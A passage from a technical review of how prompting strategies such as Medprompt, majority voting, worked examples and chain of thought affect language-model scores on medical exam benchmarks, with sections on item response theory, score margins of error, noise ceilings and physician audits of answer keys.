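Independent runs can still repeat the same mistake if the model strongly favors one wrong answer. The formula accounts for this with a low *p* for that question, but it is inaccurate if one average *p* is used for all the questions. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on MedQA before Medprompt's vote. If it had an 88.4% chance of answering each question correctly, five votes would have raised the score to at least 98.7%. The score rose only to 90.2%, so most of the remaining errors were probably on questions that GPT-4 repeatedly got wrong.

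True dependence between runs would shrink the effect of voting further. If all five runs copied a single answer half of the time, the gain at *p* = 0.6 would fall from 8 points to 4. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for such dependence by simulating independent votes. They used other sets of runs to estimate which wrong answers a model favoured on each question. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement seen when a vote was wrong. For five open models, it reproduced practically all of it. Independence is therefore a fair approximation for four-choice questions. It was a poorer one for GPT-4.1 on AIME, a mathematics contest with numerical answers, where the simulation reproduced 59% to 78% of the agreement.

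Voting can also raise the average score while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers per GPQA Diamond question from two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average scores still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were fewer but larger than the losses. Both models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the shares of questions harmed include any drop, however small.

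*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) reports that when two small models voted over five runs, the winning answer had at most two votes in 80% to 90% of the cases where voting was harmful. But answers that win by a wide margin can also be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a GPQA Diamond question in at least 80% of 50 runs, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The share of votes for an answer therefore estimates how often the model will repeat it, which can be very different from the chance that it is correct. Ding also found that part of the agreement came from the position of the answer choices, which is a reason to shuffle them as Medprompt does.

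Different models share mistakes too. Nananukul and Kejriwal combined their twelve models in one majority vote, which scored 88.0% over all four benchmarks, against 88.3% for the best single model. On 94 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer.

When a model already answers almost every question correctly, voting has few errors left to correct. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested voting across five runs on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Voting raised the six strongest models' scores by 0.4 to 1.7 points over their first runs. Ku attributes the small gains to errors that the models repeat in all five runs, but voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 first-run errors and introduced none. However, GPT-5 had scored 98.8% with single answers in the study's baseline test, only 0.2 points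 below its voted score of 99.0%, so much of the apparent gain may come from a weak first run.

### Item response theory

Accuracy gives every question the same weight. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, instead places the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions on one scale. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply a version in which the chance *P* of a correct answer follows a logistic curve:

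$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With *a* = 1, the chance is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 95% when it is three units above. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

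Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down ability. It equals the square of the curve's slope, *aP*(1 − *P*), divided by the variance of a right-or-wrong answer, *P*(1 − *P*):

$$I = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P)$$

For a given *a*, information is greatest at *P* = 0.5, where *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.25. At *P* = 0.95 it is 0.0475, about a fifth as much, and at *P* = 0.99 it is about a twenty-fifth as much. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each of MedQA's 1,273 questions correctly, the whole test gives as much information about its ability as 242 questions it has a 50% chance of getting right. If the model has the same overall score but always gets some questions right and struggles with others, the equivalent number is even smaller, because the questions it always gets right give no information.

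How informative a question is always depends on the level of ability being measured, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out. MedQA is still useful for choosing among small models, which scored from 67.5% to 94.0% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, but the strongest models are harder to rank. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) estimated question information at five levels of ability and found that it was close to zero for a large share of the questions, especially at the lowest and highest levels. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model improving during training and found that the most informative questions in a common-sense benchmark shifted from very easy to very difficult ones. This is the statistical reason for using hard subsets, which remove questions that nearly every model answers correctly.

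### The margin of error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the margin of error of a benchmark score by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. For a score *s* on *n* questions, the 95% confidence interval is then

$$s \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With *s* = 0.95 and *n* = 1,273, the square root is 0.0061, so the interval extends about 1.2 points, or 15 questions, on either side. Repeating the test and averaging the scores removes the chance variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

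At a score of 50%, the margin would be 2.7 points, so the score looks more precise near the top. But a given difference in ability also produces a much smaller difference in score there. With *a* = 1, an ability gain of 0.2 units raises a model's score from 50% to 55%, which is well outside the margin. The same gain raises a score of 95% to 95.9%, which is within the smaller margin at that level.

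The leading models of 2026 are closer together than that. Nananukul and Kejriwal's best two tied on MedQA at 94.66%, and the fourth scored 93.95%, nine questions fewer. Their confidence intervals overlap, but Miller recommends comparing models question by question, which is more precise. By that method, a nine-question lead would be significant only if there were no more than 21 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The fourth model would have to miss at least 62 of the 68 questions that a leader missed, which is unlikely even for models that often fail together. Such unproven rankings are common. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these comparisons, found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in one public ranking were not significant.

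*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level the benchmark allows. MedQA appears to meet both conditions. PubMedQA meets the first, since its best scores are also close together, but they are around 80%. It would be saturated too only if few of the questions that models still miss have a correct answer they could find.

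### What a near-perfect score implies about the upper limit

Any score a model reaches is a lower bound on *C(M)*, the highest score it can reach under any set-up. A better prompt, such as Medprompt, raises that lower bound. This fits the statement by Nori and colleagues in the Medprompt paper that prompting can "unlock deeper specialist capabilities".

More computation does not always give a better bound on what a model can do. On the test with 80% hard questions, a single run scores 34% and a vote scores 24.5%, so an evaluator who reports only the vote understates the model's ability. Using the answer key to pick the better set-up for each question would overstate it, because a user who does not know the answers cannot make that choice. Bahuguna calculated that choosing the number of votes this way would raise Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA Diamond from 34.2% to 48.6%.

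Near 100%, the lower bound on accuracy is almost exact, since a model that scores 95% can gain at most 5 points. But the closer a score is to 100%, the less precisely it measures ability. On the logistic curve with *a* = 1, scores of 95%, 97% and 99% correspond to abilities 2.9, 3.5 and 4.6 units above the difficulty of the questions, and 100% corresponds to no finite ability. GPT-6.1 Sol's 96.86% on MedQA shows that the model can answer at least that share of such questions, but gives little indication of how much harder they could become before it began to fail.

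This also limits what a test can show about prompts. Ku gave GPT-5 the law school questions with three different prompts: a bare question, an expert persona with prescribed reasoning steps, and an instruction to reply with one letter. The scores were 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. No prompt could have beaten the best of these by more than 1.2 points, so the test could not have revealed a large improvement.

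Several assumptions behind this argument could fail. The logistic curve rises to 100%, but on a test with errors in its answer key, the real curve levels off at the noise ceiling. The theory also treats ability as a single number, although medical exams test recall, reading and reasoning, and a model may improve at only one of them. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they modeled several abilities, but they used general benchmarks rather than medical ones.

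The calculations of information and sampling error also assume that the questions are unrelated once ability is taken into account. Groups of similar questions violate this assumption, and when Miller corrected for such groups in a reading test, the standard error was three times as large. MedQA's question pool may also be narrower than the licensing exam, and is certainly narrower than medical practice. If test questions contaminated a model's training data, its accuracy on new questions may be lower than its score.

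## The same prompts on other models

Microsoft's published tests of Medprompt in 2023 all used GPT-4. Later studies tested its components separately on other models. Voting usually raised scores a little, but worked examples, which had helped GPT-4, often lowered them. Asking for written reasoning raised one small model's MedQA score by almost 17 points and lowered another's MedMCQA score by almost 6.

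### o1-preview in 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Users pay for the model's reasoning but cannot read it.

Nori and colleagues gave o1-preview the tests they had used for Medprompt. They report 96.0% on MedQA with a zero-shot prompt, against 90.2% for GPT-4 with Medprompt. The 96.0% probably includes a vote over 15 runs. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*, a summary by the same team, gives 94.9% for the plain prompt and a gain of 1.1 points from such a vote, which add up to 96.0%. Even 94.9% is 4.7 points above GPT-4 with Medprompt, or about 60 more correct answers, with one call per question and no examples.

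The summary also shows how each change to the prompt affected o1-preview, in points above or below the plain prompt:

| Test | Plain prompt (%) | Five random examples | Five nearest examples | Detailed instructions | Vote over 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.9 | −1.4 | −2.2 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| MedMCQA | 81.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| Medical subjects of MMLU | 94.6 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
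| Japanese licensing exam | 95.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| USMLE sample exam | 94.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| USMLE self-assessment | 91.8 | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +1.3 |

Voting raised the score on every test. On MedQA, o1-preview answered about 28 fewer questions correctly when its prompt included the examples most similar to each question. Nori and colleagues suspect that seeing several similar examples confused it. The examples contained questions and answers without reasoning, and OpenAI advises against prompting o1 models for chain of thought, so these experiments tested only parts of Medprompt.

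The evidence against including examples in the prompt is weaker outside MedQA. Microsoft reports that adding the nearest examples lowered o1-preview's average score from 94.2% to 93.7%. Those averages match the individual test results only if MedMCQA is left out, and the same examples raised the MedMCQA score by 1.2 points. When all six tests are weighted equally, the average loss is about 0.2 points.

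Nori and colleagues also tried to change how long the model reasoned. In one prompt, they wrote that the user was in an emergency and needed a quick answer. In another, they told the model to take as much time as it needed and added that the user would be very sad about a hasty mistake. The unhurried prompt produced more reasoning and higher scores on four of five tests, including MedQA (95.1% against 94.3%) and the Japanese exam (96.7% against 95.3%). The hurried prompt did slightly better on MMLU. The two prompts also differ in tone, not only in how much reasoning they produce. On MedQA, the unhurried prompt beat the plain prompt by only 0.2 points.

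o1-preview did not lead on three of the tests. GPT-4 with Medprompt answered six more of the 265 questions correctly on clinical knowledge, one of the MMLU subjects. GPT-4o, a cheaper successor to GPT-4 that lacks built-in reasoning, answered one more of the 272 questions correctly on professional medicine. On the self-assessment for Step 3, the last part of the US licensing exam, the first release of GPT-4 scored 81.3%, o1-preview 80.7% and GPT-4o 80.6%. These three quite different models may have scored almost the same because some questions refer to images that they did not receive.

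### An exam held after the training cutoff

To reduce the risk of contamination, Nori and colleagues built a new test from the February 2024 Japanese medical licensing exam, held after o1-preview's training cutoff. They kept 275 five-choice questions that had one correct answer and no images, and left them in Japanese. Candidates need about 80% to pass the real exam. They also fail if they pick four or more "forbidden" options, a rule the study did not apply.

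With a plain prompt, o1-preview answered 263 questions correctly (95.6%). The study's headline figure of 98.2%, which is seven more correct answers, again seems to include voting. The model cannot have memorised these questions, although it may have seen similar ones from earlier years.

GPT-4 Turbo came out three months before the exam. It scored 87.3% with five examples and 92.7% with Medprompt, a gain of 5.4 points or about 15 questions. On MedQA, Medprompt had added 6.3 points over five random examples. The similar gain on unseen questions is good evidence that Medprompt does more than help a model recall a benchmark it has memorised. GPT-4o reached the same 92.7% with a plain prompt.

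### The cost of higher scores

Nori and colleagues calculated the cost of answering all 1,273 MedQA questions at October 2024 prices. GPT-4o with a few examples scored about 88% for roughly $5. GPT-4o with Medprompt scored about 92% for $50, and o1-preview with a five-run vote scored about 96% for $500. Each step added about 51 correct answers, so each additional correct answer cost about 90 cents in the first step and almost $9 in the second. However, a single run of o1-preview was cheaper and more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

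Prices have fallen a lot since then. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal paid 84 cents to have DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, answer 3,076 questions, including the whole MedQA test. It scored 94.0% on MedQA, within one percentage point of o1-preview's score with a plain prompt.

Nori and colleagues concluded that o1-preview might already have reached MedQA's noise ceiling, and called for harder tests closer to medical practice. Scores have risen little since then. GPT-6.1 Sol's 96.9% is less than a percentage point above o1-preview's voted score.

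### Worked examples and chain of thought on MedGemma

MedGemma is a family of open models that Google trained for medical use. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested several prompts on the 4-billion-parameter version, using the 4,183 MedMCQA questions. The correct answer is A for 32.2% of these questions.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Share of replies read as A (%) |
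|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 47.6 | 45.9 |
| Chain of thought | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Three examples | 35.7 | 76.0 |
| Three examples and chain of thought | 40.8 | 68.4 |
| Question and choices without instructions | 43.0 | 41.2 |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered MedGemma's accuracy by 5.7 points, and worked examples lowered it by 11.9. Chain of thought turned 750 correct answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into correct ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that MedGemma had already learned ways of reasoning from its medical training, and that explicit steps disrupted them.

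#### Position bias and reordered choices

The share of A answers points to a preference for one position. The study measures this preference by comparing how often the model picks each letter with how often that letter is correct:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \left|P_{\text{pred}}(i) - P_{\text{true}}(i)\right|$$

A score of 0 means the model picks each letter as often as that letter is the correct answer. Such a model could still change its answers whenever the order of the options changes, as long as the changes balance out.

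For the direct prompt, the differences are 13.7 points for A, 3.0 for B, 3.6 for C and 7.1 for D, which gives a bias of about 0.07, but the study reports 0.137. For the three-example prompt, the formula gives 0.22, but the study reports 0.472. The highest value the formula can give on this test is 0.39, for a model that always answers D, so the reported values must come from some other calculation. With either set of values, the examples roughly tripled the bias.

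Sadanandan and Behzadan also reordered the choices in four ways and counted how often MedGemma changed its answer. It did so on 59% of questions on average. The accuracies they report are harder to explain:

| Order of the choices | Changed answers (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy expected with the old answer key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 47.6 | 48 |
| Random shuffle | 57.8 | 27.3 | 25 |
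| All choices moved by one place | 72.9 | 20.2 | 17 |
| All choices moved by two places | 69.7 | 21.9 | 17 |
| Only wrong choices swapped | 36.1 | 47.6 | 48 |

A drop to 20% would mean that MedGemma did worse than random guessing. That drop is also hard to reconcile with a separate test on 1,000 of the questions, in which the model averaged 45.1% over four different orders and its scores varied little between them.

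A grading mistake could explain the conflict. The last column gives the expected scores for a model that is right 47.6% of the time in any order and spreads its errors evenly, if a script grades the reordered questions with the original letters. These scores are close to the reported ones. However, the study's one printed example of a reordered question uses the correct new letter. The reported drop of up to 27 points is doubtful, but the order of the choices probably does affect MedGemma, since its answers agreed only 70% of the time across the four orders in the separate test.

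The separate test also included a majority vote over the four orders, which is Medprompt's choice shuffling without examples or reasoning. The vote scored 49.0%, almost 4 points above the average single run.

#### Reading the answer from token probabilities

A program can also get an answer from a model without having it generate text. The program gives the model the question, looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, and picks the most probable letter. This method, called cloze scoring in the study, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47.6% to 51.8%. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 64.5% on a sample of 1,000 questions.

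Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the models' written answers understate their knowledge. But the result may have more to do with how the study collected those answers. In the direct test, the program always wrote the most probable next token. When that token was an answer letter, cloze scoring would pick the same letter from the same prompt. The 4.2-point gap must therefore come from replies that didn't begin with an answer letter, or from a difference between the two prompts.

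The study describes a 26.3-point recovery for the larger model, but this figure compares cloze scoring on MedMCQA with written answers on PubMedQA. Because these are different tests, the figure does not measure the effect of the scoring method.

#### The output limit and the answer parser

The study cut off every reply after 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words, and a script then took the first valid letter it found as the answer. These choices can determine the score for chain-of-thought replies, though they don't matter much for one-letter replies.

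One of the printed examples describes a baby with a white, curd-like patch in the mouth. The correct answer is D, candidiasis. MedGemma started with "A) Tuberculosis", wrote that this is rare in children, moved on to B, and reached the output limit before it got to D. The script recorded A as its answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan present this as chain of thought misleading the model, but the model never gave an answer.

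They argue that parsing cannot explain the loss, because the script failed to find a letter in only 2.1% of the chain-of-thought replies. But a script that accepts the first letter will rarely fail to find one, because a discussion of the choices usually starts with A. The same flaw would raise the share of A answers, which rose from 45.9% to 52.3%. A fair test would let the model finish and take the letter from its concluding sentence. The limit does not explain the loss from worked examples without reasoning, where the expected reply is a single letter.

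Other tests of MedGemma also suggest that this set-up lost many correct answers. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measured 54.6% on MedMCQA for the same 4-billion-parameter model. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 73.0% using chain of thought on a sample of 1,000 MedMCQA questions. On PubMedQA, Sadanandan and Behzadan report 45.8% with the full abstract, which is lower than the score from always answering yes. The other two studies report about 75%.

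Medical training does not generally make chain of thought harmful. *Gaokerena* (2026) describes a Persian medical model with 8 billion parameters that beats its base model only when the prompt asks for reasoning. However, it compares a vote over five answers from the new model with single answers from the base model, so voting may account for part of the lead. In *CLEAR* (2026), most of the 17 models scored higher with chain of thought than with direct answers, and the effects were larger on MedQA than on MedMCQA or a set of published case challenges.

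Answer format affects scores in other studies too. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) asked models for a ranked list of answers instead of one letter. Adding a chain-of-thought prompt lowered the MedQA score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 74.4% to 27.9%, even under the more lenient of two scoring methods. One instruction is unlikely to have removed most of the model's medical knowledge. On 108 questions from a Spanish exam, *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) found that three models were 4 to 5 points less accurate when they generated a full answer than when they only chose a label, and Gemma-3-27B fell from 77% to 62%.

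### Medprompt's components on Llama 3.1 8B

*Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous conference submission, repeats Medprompt's ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that runs on a single graphics processor. The effects on MedQA, in points, differ greatly from those on GPT-4:

| Component added | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five random examples, answers only | +2.2 | −5.7 |
| Reasoning in the examples | +3.4 | +19.1 |
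| Nearest examples instead of random ones | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Vote over five shuffled runs | +1.8 | +2.0 |

Llama scored 47.4% with a plain prompt and 61.3% with five nearest examples that included reasoning. Its best result on the full set was 64.0%, with no examples and an instruction to think step by step. With only one nearest example that included reasoning, it scored 57.2%. According to the study, this is because a small model cannot ignore the irrelevant parts of an example and gives a single example too much weight.

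The vote is the only component with nearly the same effect on both models, but the evidence for Llama is thin. The study tested the vote on Llama without examples on 500 questions, and the score rose from 62.8% to 64.8%, or ten more correct answers. It is also unclear which questions the other results cover. The study says they come from the MedQA test split, but a footnote counts more than 14,000 of them, and all of English MedQA has 12,723.

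The score of 64.0% itself is plausible. Two other studies that used chain of thought with this model on the usual 1,273 questions found 64.7% and 67.5%.

### Selective reasoning and self-correction

Written reasoning takes time and money, and a question that asks for a single fact may not need it. *To Reason or Not to* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a prompt that tells the model to judge first whether a question requires reasoning, and to write out the steps only if it does. Medprompt+ had used a similar judgement to weight its votes. The paper compares this selective method with full chain of thought on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. The test questions include HeadQA, a set of Spanish health-care exam questions.

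| Test | Llama, full (%) | Llama, selective (%) | Time saved (%) | Qwen, full (%) | Qwen, selective (%) | Time saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 64.7 | 64.0 | 29 | 57.1 | 54.6 | 16 |
| MedMCQA | 58.3 | 56.7 | 26 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 23 |
| PubMedQA | 74.8 | 72.8 | 13 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 45 |
| HeadQA | 70.9 | 68.0 | 19 | 66.0 | 71.7 | 18 |

The selective method was always faster, but accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons, by up to 2.9 points. The largest change was Qwen's gain of 14 questions out of 244 on HeadQA. Zhan and colleagues describe the losses as at most about 4%, measured relative to the original score rather than in points. Reply length fell less consistently than time, and Llama's replies were slightly longer on two of the tests.

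The main comparison has no column for direct answers, so it does not show how much accuracy the reasoning added. Another experiment varied the length of reasoning the prompt requested from Qwen. Accuracy tended to rise as the requested length increased to 200 or 300 words, and then decline. The MedGemma study's limit of about 190 words would have cut off replies of that length.

Asking a model to check its own work has even less effect. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answer with chain of thought and then review the answer as a critic. If the model found an error, it revised its answer and reviewed it again, up to ten times.

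Having each model review its own answers raised GPT-4o's score on MedQA from 87.8% to 88.8% and GPT-4o-mini's from 74.8% to 76.0%. On HeadQA, GPT-4o answered two fewer questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini's score did not change. On PubMedQA, both models lost about 2 points. GPT-4o accepted its first answer on more than 85% of the questions in each set, so the review could change only the remainder. More rounds of review did not steadily improve scores. The reviewing model has no new information and may repeat the misconception that caused the error.

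### Absorbed by training or no room to improve

Prompting adds much less to the MedQA scores of newer models than it added to GPT-4's. Newer models may have learned in training to do what the prompts used to elicit, since a reasoning model already works through the question without being asked. Or the prompts may still work, but the models make too few errors on MedQA for prompting to raise their scores much. In the first case, a plain prompt comes close to showing the most a model can do, but in the second it could still understate the model's ability on harder questions.

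o1-preview's lower error rate explains well why voting adds fewer points than it did with GPT-4. Medprompt's five-run vote reduced GPT-4's error rate on MedQA from 11.6% to 9.8%, a 16% reduction. With o1-preview, Microsoft measured a gain of 0.7 points from five runs, which cut the 5.1% error rate by 14%. Voting removed a similar share of errors in both cases, so o1-preview's training does not seem to have made voting redundant.

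Worked examples lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA. A lack of room for improvement can shrink a gain to zero, but it can't cause a loss. Examples had shown GPT-4 what kind of reply to give, and later models may no longer need that. But that would only make the examples unnecessary, so the loss must have some further cause, such as distraction.

MedMCQA should offer a better comparison, because models still miss many of its questions. Medprompt raised GPT-4's score from 72.4% to 79.1%, removing 24% of its errors. Detailed instructions and a 15-run vote raised o1-preview's score from 81.4% to about 84%, removing only 14%. This favours absorption if the remaining questions have correct answer keys. But the best score on the sample that Nananukul and Kejriwal used in 2026 was 83.8%, almost the same as o1-preview's two years earlier. The lack of improvement could mean that 84% is close to the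 highest attainable score.

The newest medical results provide little evidence about prompting, because Nananukul and Kejriwal gave every model the same prompt and Freyer and colleagues used neither examples nor voting.

The most useful comparison comes from a task with plenty of room. Kopka and Feufel, in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, gave ten OpenAI models 45 descriptions of symptoms that real patients had posted online. The models had to recommend emergency care, an ordinary doctor's appointment or self-care. One of the prompts told them to compare the case with typical cases, imagine following the usual advice, and revise it if it would not work. Kopka and Feufel ran GPT-5.1 both with and without its built-in reasoning:

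| GPT-5.1 | Plain prompt (%) | Case-comparison prompt (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 64.0 | 71.1 | 7.1 |
| Reasoning on | 70.7 | 74.7 | 4.0 |

With built-in reasoning off, the prompt raised GPT-5.1's score to about the level it reached with reasoning on and a plain prompt. With reasoning on, the prompt still helped, but less. We would expect both results if built-in reasoning already does part of what the prompt does. However, there were only 45 cases, each run ten times, so a gain of 4 points is equivalent to fewer than two cases. Across the ten models, most of the improvement came from recommending self-care more often, so the prompt may have made the models less cautious rather than better at reasoning.

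GPT-5.2 fits neither explanation. With reasoning on, it scored 52.0% with the plain prompt and 53.1% with the case-comparison prompt, although it had plenty of room to improve. It almost never recommended self-care, whichever prompt was used. Kopka and Feufel suspect that OpenAI had made this version more inclined to send people to a doctor. If so, training had instilled a tendency that the prompts could not change.

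Built-in reasoning can also help one model more than another on the same test. In *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, it raised ChatGPT-5's score from 60.7% to 77.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 82.7% to 85.7%. These results compare model settings, not prompts, but they show that reasoning can still have a large effect on a test where scores have room to rise.

A stronger experiment would use a model whose reasoning can be switched off, on several hundred medical questions of which it answers about half correctly. It would compare a plain prompt with each of Medprompt's components in both modes, at the same total cost. If training has already taught the model to do what a component does, that component should help with reasoning off and add little with reasoning on. If the component's effect was hidden on MedQA only because scores were already too high to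 improve much, it should help in both modes. Doctors would need to check the answer keys, because errors in them would limit the highest measurable score and could hide gains.

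## What audits of the exam questions found

Errors in an answer key limit the score that any model can reach, whatever the prompt. Since 2024, physicians and language models have checked the keys of the main medical benchmarks. Researchers have also changed the format or wording of the questions to find out what a correct answer depends on.

### Physicians' review of MedQA

In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) had physicians review the whole MedQA test set to interpret the score of Med-Gemini, a version of Google's Gemini with medical fine-tuning and web search. Med-Gemini had answered 91.1% of the questions correctly, 0.9 points (about 11 questions) more than GPT-4 with Medprompt.

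Eighteen US primary care physicians took part, and at least three of them reviewed each question. Before seeing the answer key, they selected every choice they considered right and reported whether the question referred to something missing, such as a figure or a laboratory result. They then saw the key and could revise their answer. A final answer that left out the key's choice counted as a vote that the key was wrong, and one that included several choices counted as a vote that the question was ambiguous.

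Saab and colleagues combined the votes by drawing random committees of three from each question's reviewers 1,000 times. When all three members had to agree, the committees found missing information in 3.8% of questions on average, a wrong answer key in 2.9% and ambiguity in 0.7%. The total is 7.4%, or about 94 questions.

This rule is less strict than it sounds, because the same reviewer could fill more than one seat on a committee. If two of a question's three reviewers object to it, objectors fill all three seats with a probability of (2/3)³, or about 30%. Such a question adds about 0.3 to the average count, even though one of its reviewers did not object.

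#### Why the percentages do not subtract from 100

Several models have since scored above 92.6%, the maximum that subtracting 7.4 from 100 would suggest. This is possible because a model can match the answer key even on a faulty question. If a photograph is missing, the patient's history may be enough, and on an ambiguous question the model may pick the same choice as the exam's writers. It may even match a wrong key if it learned the same outdated fact or saw the question in training.

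Let *f* be the share of questions with a given fault, and *g* the chance that a model with perfect medical knowledge still matches the key on them. The noise ceiling is then

$$C_{\text{noise}} = 1 - \sum_i f_i\,(1-g_i)$$

If such a model guesses at random when information is missing (*g* = 1/4), never matches a wrong key (*g* = 0) and matches the key on half of the ambiguous questions (*g* = 1/2), the ceiling is 100 − 2.85 − 2.9 − 0.35 = 93.9%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.86%, so either these faults lower scores less than assumed or the physicians objected to some sound questions.

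Med-Gemini's results suggest that faulty questions lowered its score only slightly. When Saab and colleagues removed the questions with missing information or a wrong key, its score rose from 91.1% to 91.8%. This removed about 85 questions and reduced Med-Gemini's errors from 113 to about 97. It had been marked wrong on 19% of the removed questions, compared with 8% of the rest, but the removed questions accounted for only about one in seven of its errors.

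A looser rule, which required only two votes out of three to remove a question, discarded up to 20.9% of the test and raised Med-Gemini's score to 92.9%. Med-Gemini had matched the answer key on about 84% of the discarded questions. Part of the increase in score might have occurred even if every key were right, because physicians disagree more about hard questions and removing those questions makes the test easier.

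The physicians' answers to the same question overlapped by only about 50% before they saw the answer key and by about 75% afterwards. On questions that Med-Gemini missed, the overlap rose from 36% to 55%. The key may have reminded the physicians of something they knew, or they may have deferred to it, in which case 2.9% is too low an estimate of wrong keys. The estimate could also be too high, because primary care physicians were judging questions from every specialty without being told to look anything up, and they may have rejected some correct keys.

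### Examples of faulty questions

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) had one practising physician review samples from four of the 30 medical benchmarks in their *Medmarks* suite. They print examples of faults but give no error rate. Three of the MedQA questions refer to material that is missing. One asks about a photograph of a woman's nails, another asks about the treatment of a man with chest pain and depends on his electrocardiogram, and a third refers to a study summary "above".

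The MedMCQA examples are worse. A dental question about the right blade angle has the choices "A", "B", "C" and "D", with no angles. A question about the concentration of an eye drug lists four numbers without units. Another asks when "blockers" are indicated. The physician assumed this meant beta-blockers, and a model can make the same assumption, so the question may still test knowledge.

The PubMedQA examples probably affect test scores less. One is "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?" It looks like the output of a script that PubMedQA's creators used to turn article titles into extra training questions by adding "do" or "does" to the front. The 500 test questions come from titles that were already written as questions.

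### What fourteen models solve and miss

In November 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal published the most detailed comparison of current models on these benchmarks. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers, plus two open-weight models of known size, but most of their analyses use only the first twelve. They tested the models on the three older benchmarks and on MedBullets, a set of 303 clinical cases for people preparing for the later parts of the US licensing exam.

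| Benchmark | Questions | Lowest score (%) | Best score (%) | Solved by all twelve | Missed by all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 67.5 | 94.7 | 668 (52%) | 12 (0.9%) |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 58.4 | 83.8 | 395 (40%) | 48 (4.8%) |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 74.8 | 81.6 | 286 (57%) | 42 (8.4%) |
| MedBullets | 303 | 57.4 | 89.1 | 99 (33%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| All four | 3,076 | 65.2 | 88.3 | 1,448 (47%) | 107 (3.5%) |

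Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first place on MedQA and MedMCQA. Qwen led on PubMedQA and Luna on MedBullets. Qwen's PubMedQA score is 3.6 points above the human figure of 78%, but the human figure lies at the edge of the confidence interval for Qwen's score.

All twelve models solve the same 47% of the questions and miss the same 3.5%, so only about half of the set can distinguish between them. Those questions mostly separate weak models from strong ones. The four leading models disagree on only 445 questions, or 14% of the set.

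#### The 107 questions that every model missed

On 94 of these questions, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. Random picks among the wrong answers would have produced such agreement on only about 20. The agreement could mean that the answer key is wrong, or that the models learned the same misconception from similar training data.

Nananukul and Kejriwal describe three common situations. In MedMCQA, some choices contain garbled text, including the one marked as correct. In other questions, the most natural reading supports the models' answer. In PubMedQA, the dispute is often over whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". For example, one question is whether an ultrasound count of ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of fertility treatment better than age and a hormone level. All twelve models answered "yes", but the key is "maybe".

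The researchers then had another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, check the answer keys of 612 questions. Without seeing the tested models' answers, it chose its own answer to each question and then judged the key. A second reviewer was told to defend the published key, and an objection counted only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

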